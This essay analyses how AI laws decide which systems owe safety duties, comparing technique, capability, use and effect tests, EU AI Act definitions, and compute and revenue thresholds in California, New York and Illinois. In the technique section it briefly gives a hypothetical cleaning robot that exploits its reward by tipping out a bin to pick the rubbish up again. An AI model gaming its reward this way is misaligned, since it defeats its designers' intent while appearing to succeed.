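# When an AI system falls under safety duties: tests of technique, capability, use and effect

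## What a trigger does and what it can be tied to

A safety rule for artificial intelligence has two parts: a duty, such as reporting an accident or testing a product before sale, and a trigger, the condition that determines who owes the duty and when. Two laws can impose the same duty in the same words and still differ greatly because their triggers differ. For example, a requirement to test before release could cover every chatbot on the market or only the five largest models in the world.

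Triggers are much older than AI. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer explains what a rule is by contrasting two police officers. One has orders to ticket everyone driving above fifty-five miles per hour and only has to measure speed. The other has orders to "ensure safe driving" and has to judge each driver. On his account, a rule rests on a generalisation that stands in for a purpose. A minimum driving age, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible people from driving. Nobody can tell at a licensing counter whether an applicant is responsible, so the law uses date of birth. The limit applies even though some seventeen-year-olds are reckless and some fifteen-year-olds would drive well. If officials waived it for every mature fifteen-year-old, they would be applying the purpose directly and using the age limit only as a rule of thumb.

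Some triggers, called thresholds, compare a number with a cut-off. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from other fields. The Federal Reserve supervises a US bank more closely once its assets reach 250 billion dollars, and US law limits the lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. The report notes that most risks rise gradually, while a threshold is set at a single point. A bank with 249 billion dollars in assets is supervised less closely than one with 250 billion, though it is hardly safer.

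### Four kinds of test

A technique test for AI depends on how the makers built the system, for example on whether it learns from data. Drug laws similarly control a substance because of its chemistry, whatever the owner means to do with it.

A capability test depends on what an AI model can do, whether someone measures that ability directly or estimates it. Motorcycle licences often work in a similar way, based on engine power. A beginner may ride a small motorcycle but needs a further licence for a more powerful one, even if they would use both for the same trips. The EU AI Act, a general law on AI, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, both use the amount of computation that went into training to estimate capability.

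A use test depends on what people use a system for or the setting they use it in. Fire codes similarly go by what happens inside a building, so a warehouse that becomes a nursery school has to meet stricter rules even if the structure hasn't changed. A rule on police identification would cover face-recognition software in a police station but not the same software when it sorts holiday photographs.

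An effect test depends on the harm a system has caused or on how significantly its output affects people. Similarly, a factory that has poisoned a river must clean it up, whatever the factory makes. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, uses an effect test. It covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as a person's job, loan, housing or health care.

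An older classification, from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), sorts the sources of AI risk into three categories, "how it is made", "what it is used for" and "what it can do". It counts the power to make decisions with serious consequences for people as a capability. To illustrate, Schuett compares a virtual assistant that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays with one that can buy things. Buying things is a capability, but the seriousness of a decision also depends on whom it affects. The same program can rank songs or job applicants, which is a good reason to treat effect separately.

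Effect and use are easy to confuse because both concern a system in operation. A calendar tool that books job interviews is used in hiring, so it would meet a broad use test for employment, but it would not meet an effect test because it doesn't influence who gets the job.

### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a trained network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them. A system is the product built around one or more models. It has an interface for inputs and outputs, and often filters, stored instructions and search tools. The European Commission reads the AI Act as normally treating an AI agent (software that carries out tasks with some independence) as a system, because an agent has some form of interface.

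The boundary between an AI system and an AI model is less clear than it sounds. Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", and found many of them ambiguous about where it lies. Courts have still had to draw it. In a Chinese case over AlienChat, a chatbot application that produced obscene material, the court held the application's developers responsible rather than the maker of the underlying model, reasoning that components of the application had elicited the material.

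Developers make a model or system and supply it to others, and deployers use it in their own activities. For example, a laboratory that trains a language model is the model's developer, a software firm that builds a CV-screening product on it is the system's developer, and a supermarket chain that uses the product to choose staff is the deployer. EU law calls developers "providers". Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a company can also become a provider by commissioning a system and selling it under its own name, and a person who uses AI only in private life is not a deployer.

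The laboratory's model in this example is a general-purpose AI model, which means it can perform many different tasks and other companies can build it into many applications. The most capable general-purpose models are called frontier models.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip that performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. The AI Act's threshold for closer oversight of general-purpose models is 10²⁵ operations, which would take roughly 53,000 such chips running for a week, or a thousand running for a year.

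Regulators count the operations used to train a model, known as training compute, because they are easy to measure and can stand in for something that is hard to measure, just as a birth date stands in for responsible driving. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk.

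### Two ways of missing

Any test that relies on a proxy is over-inclusive, because it catches some harmless cases, and under-inclusive, because it misses some harmful ones. If 10 of 100 AI systems are dangerous and a test flags 20 systems, including 7 of the dangerous ones, it flags 13 harmless systems and misses 3 dangerous ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 13 | 20 |
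| Not flagged | 3 | 77 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

This test is over-inclusive by 13 systems and under-inclusive by 3. About two-thirds of the companies it burdens will be right to complain, because their systems are not dangerous. The test is still useful, because 7 of the 20 systems it covers are dangerous, compared with an average of 2 if the 20 were picked at random.

A looser cut-off might flag 40 systems and catch 9 of the 10, which adds two correct catches and 18 false alarms. Moving the cut-off along the same proxy usually reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, and only a better proxy reduces both.

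The two errors also differ in how easily officials can correct them afterwards. Schauer's example is a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest use of discretion, but turning away a bear because of the same sign extends the rule to something it never mentioned. Similarly, a regulator can exempt the owners of the 13 harmless systems without much controversy, but it generally can't impose duties on the 3 dangerous ones unless the legislature has already given it that power. This is an argument for drawing the line somewhat wide, as long as exemptions are quick and cheap to get.

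### What makes a good trigger

Writers on legal drafting and on compute thresholds have proposed several overlapping lists of what a trigger needs. Most of the items fall under five qualities.

A trigger should depend on risk. Schuett notes that industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects, so a test based on that ability alone would treat them alike, despite their different risks.

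It should also be possible to know, before any harm occurs, whether a system meets the condition. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, can evaluate a model only once it exists, and can observe its impact on the public only after release. A duty about the choice of training data makes little sense if the developer learns that the duty applies when the product is already on sale.

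People need to be able to tell whether a duty applies to them. This is partly a matter of fairness, and the US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". They also need access to the relevant information. A laboratory can find its training compute in its own records, but it may know little about what thousands of customers do with its model, especially when anyone can download it.

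Heim and Koessler regard compute as fairly robust to avoidance, since a developer who trains with less of it will generally end up with a less capable model, which removes some of the danger. A use test lacks this protection if a seller can escape it by changing how the product is marketed. Even a robust measure has to be checked, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys the EU, the US and the UK and finds that all three depend on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

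Finally, a trigger should remain suitable as AI development changes. The compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year, by Heim and Koessler's figures, so a fixed threshold catches more models every year, including some that are no longer remarkable. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so capable models begin to fall below the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore become more over-inclusive and more under-inclusive at once. Developers can also come to rely on computation that the trigger does not measure. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds count only training compute, although some deployments now owe much of their ability to inference, the computation a model uses when it answers.

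A relative definition avoids a fixed number. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts models and systems as frontier AI if their performance is no more than a year behind the best. This threshold doesn't need revising as AI improves, but a model can drop out of the category without becoming any safer.

These qualities tend to conflict, as the legal scholar Colin Diver showed in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), using the retirement of airline pilots as an example. A regulator could ground every pilot at sixty. Everyone would understand that rule, but it would ground many people who should still be flying. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" fits the purpose well, but each reader would interpret it differently. Detailed tables of age, blood pressure, eyesight and flying hours might be both objective and accurate, but they would be laborious to apply.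 Diver also tried softening the age limit with exceptions for the especially fit, and found that defining "especially fit" raised the same difficulty.

AI regulators have much the same choice. A compute threshold resembles the age limit, a ban on models that pose unreasonable risk resembles the vague standard, and a long battery of capability evaluations resembles the tables.

### Different duties, different triggers

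Diver's regulator had one duty to assign, but AI laws usually contain several, and which errors are tolerable depends on the duty. The 13 false alarms in the table would take an afternoon from each of 13 companies if the duty were to send a regulator a short notice, but they would keep 13 harmless products off the market if the duty were to withhold release.

Heim and Koessler build their proposal on this difference. They would use training compute as a first filter, which would require a developer to notify the government and examine the model for dangerous abilities. The results would then help decide which protective measures the developer must take. An early trigger that is easy to apply thus produces the evidence needed to apply a more exact one.

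Duties that arise after an event can depend on facts that become known only later. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its outcome, such as a death or serious harm to property, and an outcome is a suitable trigger for a duty to report. The Colorado law also separates its duties by time. From January 2027, a deployer must give notice before using covered software in a consequential decision, but must give a person an explanation only if the decision goes against them, and must do so within thirty days.

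Withholding release is the hardest duty to tie to a trigger. The trigger has to be accurate, because wrongly withholding a model and wrongly releasing one are both serious mistakes, and it has to work before release, when the model has not yet been widely used. Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on compute alone at this stage, provided developers can drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

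## The case for judging by technique

A technique test can apply earlier than the other tests because a developer knows how it will build a system before building it. The main argument for the test, however, is safety. Software that learns from data behaves in ways its makers did not specify and cannot fully explain, so the test's supporters argue that rules written for ordinary software fail to control it.

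In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan to anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years. Somebody chose that rule, and an inspector can find the line of code, ask for the reason and order a change.

With machine learning, developers choose the data, the architecture and a measure of success, and training adjusts the parameters until the model scores well. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use a spam filter as an example. People label emails as spam or not spam, and the filter learns patterns that no one has written down and applies them to new messages. If a bank uses a large model of this kind, an inspector who asks why it refused a loan would have to examine billions of parameters, because no single line contains the reason. A system's goals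 can also be hard to locate. The Commission notes that some objectives are implicit, meaning that no developer stated them and they arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment.

Schuett links particular failures to particular techniques. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, and it may find a loophole in the reward. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of rubbish it picks up could tip out the bin and pick the rubbish up again. It could also knock over a vase if the reward takes no account of damage. In supervised learning, which uses labelled examples like the emails above, a model can reproduce the biases in its examples. A hiring model that learns from a firm's past choices may pick up prejudices that nobody at the firm would have programmed into it.

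If this is right, makers of learned systems should owe duties that ordinary software rules omit, such as checking their training data and testing the system on cases they did not foresee. The argument is much stronger for large neural networks than for simple models. A straight line fitted to a table of house prices is also a learned system, but anyone can read the two numbers that describe it.

### The EU's definition of an AI system

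Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, which defines an "AI system", is the most prominent technique test in law. It has applied since February 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended much of the Act, left it unchanged. The Commission divides the definition into seven elements. Applying them to a simple thermostat, which turns on the heating whenever a room falls below 19 degrees, shows how much each element narrows the definition.

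| Element | The Commission's reading | Does the thermostat meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum or biological computers | Yes |
| Autonomy | Works with some independence from people | Arguably, since it switches the heating on by itself |
| Adaptiveness | May go on learning in use, but need not | No, but this element is optional |
| Objectives | Has explicit or implicit goals | Yes, a temperature |
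| Inference | Works out how to generate outputs, using AI techniques | No, a person wrote the rule |
| Outputs | Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, for example | Yes, a decision to heat |
| Influence | Can affect physical or virtual surroundings | Yes |

Most elements of the definition exclude few systems. A system can count as autonomous even if a person has to type in every input, provided nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. A model whose parameters never change after release can also meet the definition, because under it a system "may" adapt but doesn't have to.

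Whether a system counts as AI under the Act depends almost entirely on whether it can infer, a capability the Commission calls indispensable. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, part of the Act's preamble, names two families of techniques that make inference possible. These are machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. Early medical expert systems belong to the second family. Doctors supplied the rules, and the program applied them to a patient's symptoms to reach a diagnosis. Because the makers of such a system could trace every step, the argument about unexplained behaviour hardly applies to it. That is the best argument for having a legal definition, yet the definition also covers these systems.

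### Software outside the definition

The recital leaves out systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The guidelines describe four groups of software that fall outside the definition:

- **Basic data processing.** A database that finds last month's customers is outside, as is a dashboard that charts sales without recommending how to improve them.
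- **Classical heuristics.** The Commission's example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions by a fixed formula.
- **Simple prediction.** This group includes a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average, and one that estimates how long a customer will wait for support from the average of past cases.
- **Help with mathematical optimisation.** Some weather simulations use machine learning to approximate the behaviour of clouds, which makes the forecast faster to compute. Some satellite operators use it to predict traffic and share out bandwidth.

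These exclusions do not follow the line between learned and hand-written software. The Commission excludes the cloud model, which learns from data, but includes the expert system, which runs on rules from doctors. It accepts that a simple predictor may technically count as machine learning but excludes it "due to its performance", which depends on what the software achieves rather than how it was built. The guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI, yet they do not count a chess program that works by searching as AI.

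The uncertainty matters most for software with serious uses. Lenders have long used logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of an outcome, to help score applicants. The guidelines mention it among the traditional methods in the optimisation group, and treat long-established use as a sign that a system does no more than basic data processing. A lender could read this as exempting its credit score, but a regulator could reply that the passage concerns software for speeding up calculations, not scores that decide who gets a loan.

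The guidelines cannot settle such a dispute, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission approved them in draft on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. It also warns against applying the definition mechanically and declines to give a complete list of the systems it covers or excludes. Schuett rates technique tests as precise because it is easy to find out whether a system uses a given approach. That reasoning fits a test that names supervised learning much better than one that depends on "inference".

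### A first gate

The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems that meet the Act's definition to face no regulatory requirements under it. The substantial duties also depend on whether the Act prohibits a practice, whether a system falls into a high-risk category (which depends largely on its use), and whether it needs a transparency notice. General-purpose models have a separate chapter. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) summarises the Act as regulating systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability.

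The spam filter is therefore an AI system, but it carries almost no duties under the Act. If a developer used the same kind of learning to rank job applicants, the result would probably be a high-risk system. Both systems fall within the Act because of their technique, but the duties attached to each depend on its use.

The case for a somewhat broad definition is especially strong when the definition is the first of several tests. If it covers harmless software, the maker loses only the time it takes to read the later tests, but dangerous software that it leaves out never faces those tests, however serious its use. The Commission's exclusions therefore deserve more suspicion than its inclusions.

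One duty, in Article 4, applies to any system that meets the definition of AI, with no further test. It originally required every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff understood AI. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council weakened this to a duty to take measures that support such understanding, reasoning that strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular. This history supports using the definition as a first test, since it was too broad to justify a demanding duty by itself.

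### The objection to "AI" as a legal term

Schuett goes further and argues that lawmakers should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to set the scope of rules. Schuett checked definitions from computer scientists, legal scholars and governments against six requirements for a legal definition, and found that they clearly met only one, flexibility.

Existing definitions of AI are too broad because many systems that pursue goals or produce influential outputs, such as programs that play games, need no regulation. Some are also too narrow. If AI means a machine that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians does not qualify, even though it is the car that most needs regulating. Many definitions are also vague because they compare machines with human intelligence, which has no generally accepted definition. Ordinary usage does not help either, as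 John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more".

Some legal scholars answer that courts manage with imprecise words all the time. Schuett replies that vagueness is a matter of degree and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem.

The objection has less force against the AI Act than against a law that attaches heavy duties to everything called AI. Schuett partly concedes this in discussing the Commission's 2021 draft, where the term "AI" was an "empty shell" and two annexes determined the scope, one listing techniques and the other high-risk uses. The final definition relies on inference instead of a list of techniques, which makes it more adaptable but also harder to apply. An overly broad definition does little harm when it is only the first test, so the remaining objections are that the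 boundary is vague and that some harmful software may fall outside it.

Schuett would still give technique a role in legal rules. Schuett argues that a recruitment tool that uses simple statistics carries different risks from one that uses supervised learning, and that a law could distinguish between them. Schuett prefers rules that combine elements, such as one covering facial recognition systems built with supervised learning and used by police. Such a rule is mainly about a use, and the technique narrows its scope.

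### Technology-neutral law

A more radical position is that the law should ignore technique and regulate conduct or harm. The legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, whom Schuett quotes, argue that people need rules against unsafe driving rather than a rule for deciding whether a car is a robot.

A technique test can treat two systems differently even when they do the same harm. For example, one employer's software might use a hand-written rule to reject everyone with a year-long career gap, while another's uses a model that has learned to do the same. The rejected applicants are equally badly off, but the first program probably falls outside the AI Act's definition. A technique test can also encourage firms to switch to a method the law does not cover. That might be welcome if the new method is easier to inspect, but the test does not guarantee that it will be. Schuett also considers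 it highly uncertain whether today's techniques will still be in use in future.

Neutral rules are harder to keep neutral when someone has to check compliance in advance. A regulator can require every car to stop for pedestrians, whatever controls the brakes. An engineer can check a hand-written braking rule by reading it and testing its limits, but to check a learned vision system, the engineer needs trials at night and in the rain and has to know which kinds of pedestrian were missing from the training data. The evidence a manufacturer must produce therefore depends on technique, even though both cars must meet the same standard.

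Some US rules regulate "automated decision-making technology" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, Colorado's switch to this term in 2026 brings in less sophisticated software, though the law still exempts some technologies by name, including simple spreadsheets. The switch widens the technique test but keeps it. The software no longer has to be AI, but the law still doesn't cover a decision made without any covered technology.

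### Duties that only make sense for some techniques

The best reply to the neutral position is that some duties make sense only in relation to a technique. For example, Article 10 of the AI Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, requires developers who train a high-risk system's models on data to meet quality criteria for the training, validation and testing sets. Developers of high-risk systems that involve no such training must meet the criteria only for the testing sets. The amending law also introduces codes for the underlying technologies of AI systems, so that authorities can specify which technologies an outside assessor is competent to judge.

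Labelling duties are a more contested example. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers of systems that generate or manipulate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A deployer that makes a deep fake in its professional work must tell viewers that the content is artificial.

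The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) make technique the first condition of both duties, because each applies only if the system is an AI system. Under these rules, a studio that builds a realistic video of a flooded city by hand in conventional graphics software does not have to label it, but it would have to label the same video if it came from an AI generator. Yet one stated purpose of the rules is to reduce deception, and either video could deceive viewers equally.

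Two practical reasons support the distinction. The Commission is concerned about manipulation "at scale", and a generator lets people without a studio's skill or budget produce convincing fakes in large numbers. It is also convenient to regulate the generator's provider, who can cover every customer at once by building marking into the model, the generation process or a later step. A weaker defence is that a label reading "made with AI" would be false on the hand-built video. This is true but rather circular, since lawmakers could have required a label reading "not real" on both.

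Even here, technique alone does not decide what must be marked or labelled. The marking duty does not cover source code, single words or messages that pass only between machines, and it exempts systems that only assist with standard editing. For deep fakes, the deployer must also consider how the content would appear to its likely audience, including any children or older people. A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff needs a label even if nobody means to deceive them, but a cheese advertisement in which mice argue about the best variety does not.

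## The case for capability, measured by training compute

A regulator can know how a company built a general-purpose model and what the company sells it for without knowing how much damage the model could do. Suppose a model can guide a person with ordinary laboratory skills through making a dangerous virus, but its developer sells it for office work and almost every customer uses it for that. Under a use test, the model would count as office software. The danger comes from the rare customer who wants to make the virus, or from a thief who copies the model, and neither will declare a use that appears on a regulator's list.

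California's legislature reasoned this way when it passed SB 53. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it names hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers of advanced models, and attributes them to malfunctions as well as malicious use. Heim and Koessler add that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily. If a coding model puts a security flaw into one program in a thousand, the flaw matters far more when most banks use the model than when a few hobbyists do.

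The developer is also the party best placed to act. Before release, one company holds the model and can test it, train it to refuse certain requests, limit who gets access or keep it in-house. After release it has fewer options, and nobody can recall the model if the public can download its parameters. A supermarket that uses a product built on the model to screen CVs can't easily find out what information about viruses the model can provide, and has no reason to check.

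Many of these abilities are also valuable. A model that understands viruses well enough to be dangerous could also help a vaccine laboratory, and a model that finds security flaws can help the people who repair them. A capability test applies to such models whether they are used to harm or to help. Supporters of the test can accept this if the duty is to examine the model and report on it, but meeting the test would be a poor reason to ban the model.

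### Why lawmakers count operations

A direct test is the obvious trigger for duties aimed at dangerous ability, but it has to wait for a finished model. Lawmakers have therefore turned to training compute, and the main evidence for doing so comes from scaling laws. Researchers have found that a model's loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Loss is roughly how badly a model predicts data, and models with lower loss tend to be more able.

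The second step is less reliable than the first. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues write that performance rises with compute "with occasional surprising leaps". A regulator could predict a model's average performance from its compute and still misjudge the specific skill it is concerned about.

Pistillo and colleagues also give practical reasons for using compute. Every model needs it for training, and it can be counted, so people who measure it honestly should get roughly the same figure. Training a leading model costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without naming them. Heim and Koessler point out that a company renting out the chips could confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's trade secrets, although regulators still depend on what developers tell them.

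Providers can also estimate training compute early. *Recital 112* of the EU AI Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that training takes considerable planning and that providers allocate compute in advance. A provider must therefore notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will.

Heim and Koessler concede that other measures track risk better, such as evaluations of the finished model and "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. They reject these as a first test because each is much harder to determine than raw training compute.

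### Working out the number

Developers commonly estimate the compute for a language model's main training run with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is roughly six operations per parameter per token.

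Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The result is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of California's 10²⁶. The same network would have crossed the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens and would need about 41 trillion to cross California's. Its developer could calculate these figures before buying any chips.

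The hardware gives a second estimate of training compute. On A100 chips, this training run would take about 200,000 chip-weeks at full speed, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. An auditor could compare the two estimates and ask questions if they were far apart.

The formula covers only the main training run, known as pre-training. Developers then improve the model with fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material, and often with reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would not count this later work. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the compute (14 per cent in the largest case they knew of for such models), and that nobody wants to recalculate the total whenever a customer adjusts a model. The EU Act's preamble, however, counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, and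 SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer.

The lawmakers are probably right now. Heim and Koessler themselves report that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capability by as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Their figures for how much compute those improvements take also date from 2024, before developers began training "reasoning" models with extensive reinforcement learning. If a rule counted only pre-training compute, developers would have a reason to move more work into the later stages.

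### The EU line and the American line

The first compute threshold in law came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which imposed reporting duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined the same figure with a training cost above 100 million dollars. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and asked in his veto message whether a threshold should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks.

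A year later California enacted SB 53, which keeps the 10²⁶ figure but changes the duties substantially. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the new law much narrower than its predecessor and describes its approach as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to keep developers accountable. A crude proxy for capability is easier to accept when the main consequence of exceeding the threshold is having to publish documents.

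The EU AI Act treats training compute only as evidence of a model's capabilities. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is classified as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

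The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* sets out the criteria it weighs, which include compute, the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set. Providers of models classed as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

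Three US states make compute part of the definition itself. Under SB 53, a "frontier model" is a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a specialised protein-design tool would probably fall outside the law however much compute went into it. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations.

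New York's RAISE Act originally had a cost floor of 100 million dollars and covered models made by distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that the 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's language. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

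Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Act uses the same definition, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies it as the first US law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, although many of the Illinois duties start in 2028.

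| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Role of the line | Presumption of high capability | Definition | Definition | Definition |
| Revenue for heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Can a developer argue its way out? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can officials bring in a model below the line? | Yes | No | No | No |
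| Who can move the line? | The Commission | The legislature | The legislature | The legislature |

The EU places the model with 405 billion parameters in the class by default, and its provider has to argue for its exclusion. None of the three states would treat the model as a frontier model, even if an evaluator showed that it could do something dangerous.

### The size of the company

The three states add a second trigger, based on the company's revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. In California, every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their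 models internally.

In New York, only large developers face penalties for failing to publish a document or report an incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits its penalties in the same way. Smaller frontier developers in those states therefore have duties but risk little by ignoring them.

Revenue is a fair measure of who can afford a compliance department, but a poor measure of danger. A laboratory could raise five billion dollars from investors, sell nothing, and train a model with 10²⁷ operations. It would owe only the lighter duties because it has no revenue, while a retailer with revenue of 600 million dollars would owe the full set for a much weaker model just over the compute threshold. Even if the laboratory's sales then rose sharply, it could stay in the lighter tier for up to a year, because the tier depends on revenue in the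 previous calendar year.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make a more ambitious case for company-level triggers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate the company instead of the model, and decide which companies to cover by something like their total spending on AI research and development, which would cover a laboratory with no sales.

It would also suit duties that concern a company's conduct as a whole. A company uses the same security staff to guard all its models, and it may run risks with a model it never releases. If it divides its compute among several smaller models, each might stay under a per-model threshold, but its total spending would be the same. SB 53 partly takes this approach, because its safety framework describes how a company manages risk. However, the law still applies to a company only if one of its models crosses 10²⁶ operations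 of training compute.

A company-level trigger misses the small team that builds something dangerous on a small budget, perhaps starting from a model that somebody else paid to train. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation. The revenue tier therefore depends on a judgement that dangerous abilities still require a great deal of money, and that judgement becomes weaker as training gets cheaper.

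### How many models cross the line

When the Biden administration chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023, no model on the market had reached it, but that does not make it the point at which models become dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation, which wants a different definition, sees no strong technical basis for either threshold. Even Heim and Koessler admit that they are highly uncertain how much risk goes with a given amount of compute.

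Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will cross each compute threshold. They project the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year, and estimate the share that developers will use to train models for release. They then divide that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

| Training compute | Public models, April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2028 (median) | 90% interval |
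|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

More models pass the compute threshold each year than the year before. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures the Center for Data Innovation cites, projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

These are counts of models, not legal obligations. Some of the models will be available only in China, and some generate images or video and may not count as general-purpose. But Kumar and Manning use a database of notable models, which leaves out many obscure ones, and they don't count companies that may acquire duties by modifying someone else's model. There will be fewer companies than models, since a single laboratory can release several models a year.

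Whether the growth is a defect depends on the threshold's purpose. If the purpose is to watch the few most advanced developers, a threshold that covers 81 models has failed. But if a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself, the eightieth model to reach it is about as dangerous as the first, and the law should cover all of them. The legislature included both ideas in SB 53's findings. It referred to risks from "the very most advanced" systems and to not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also anticipated catastrophic risk from models behind the frontier.

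A relative threshold would suit the first purpose. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But it would be less predictable for developers, who would need to know how much compute their rivals had used, which rivals often keep secret.

### Getting the same ability with less compute

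As training runs use more compute, a fixed threshold catches too many models. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose that an alarming ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 and that the requirement halves every year. A developer could reach it by 2027 without exceeding the American threshold, and by 2031 without reaching the EU's. Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual progress rather than evasion and gives regulators time to respond, but that holds only if somebody does respond.

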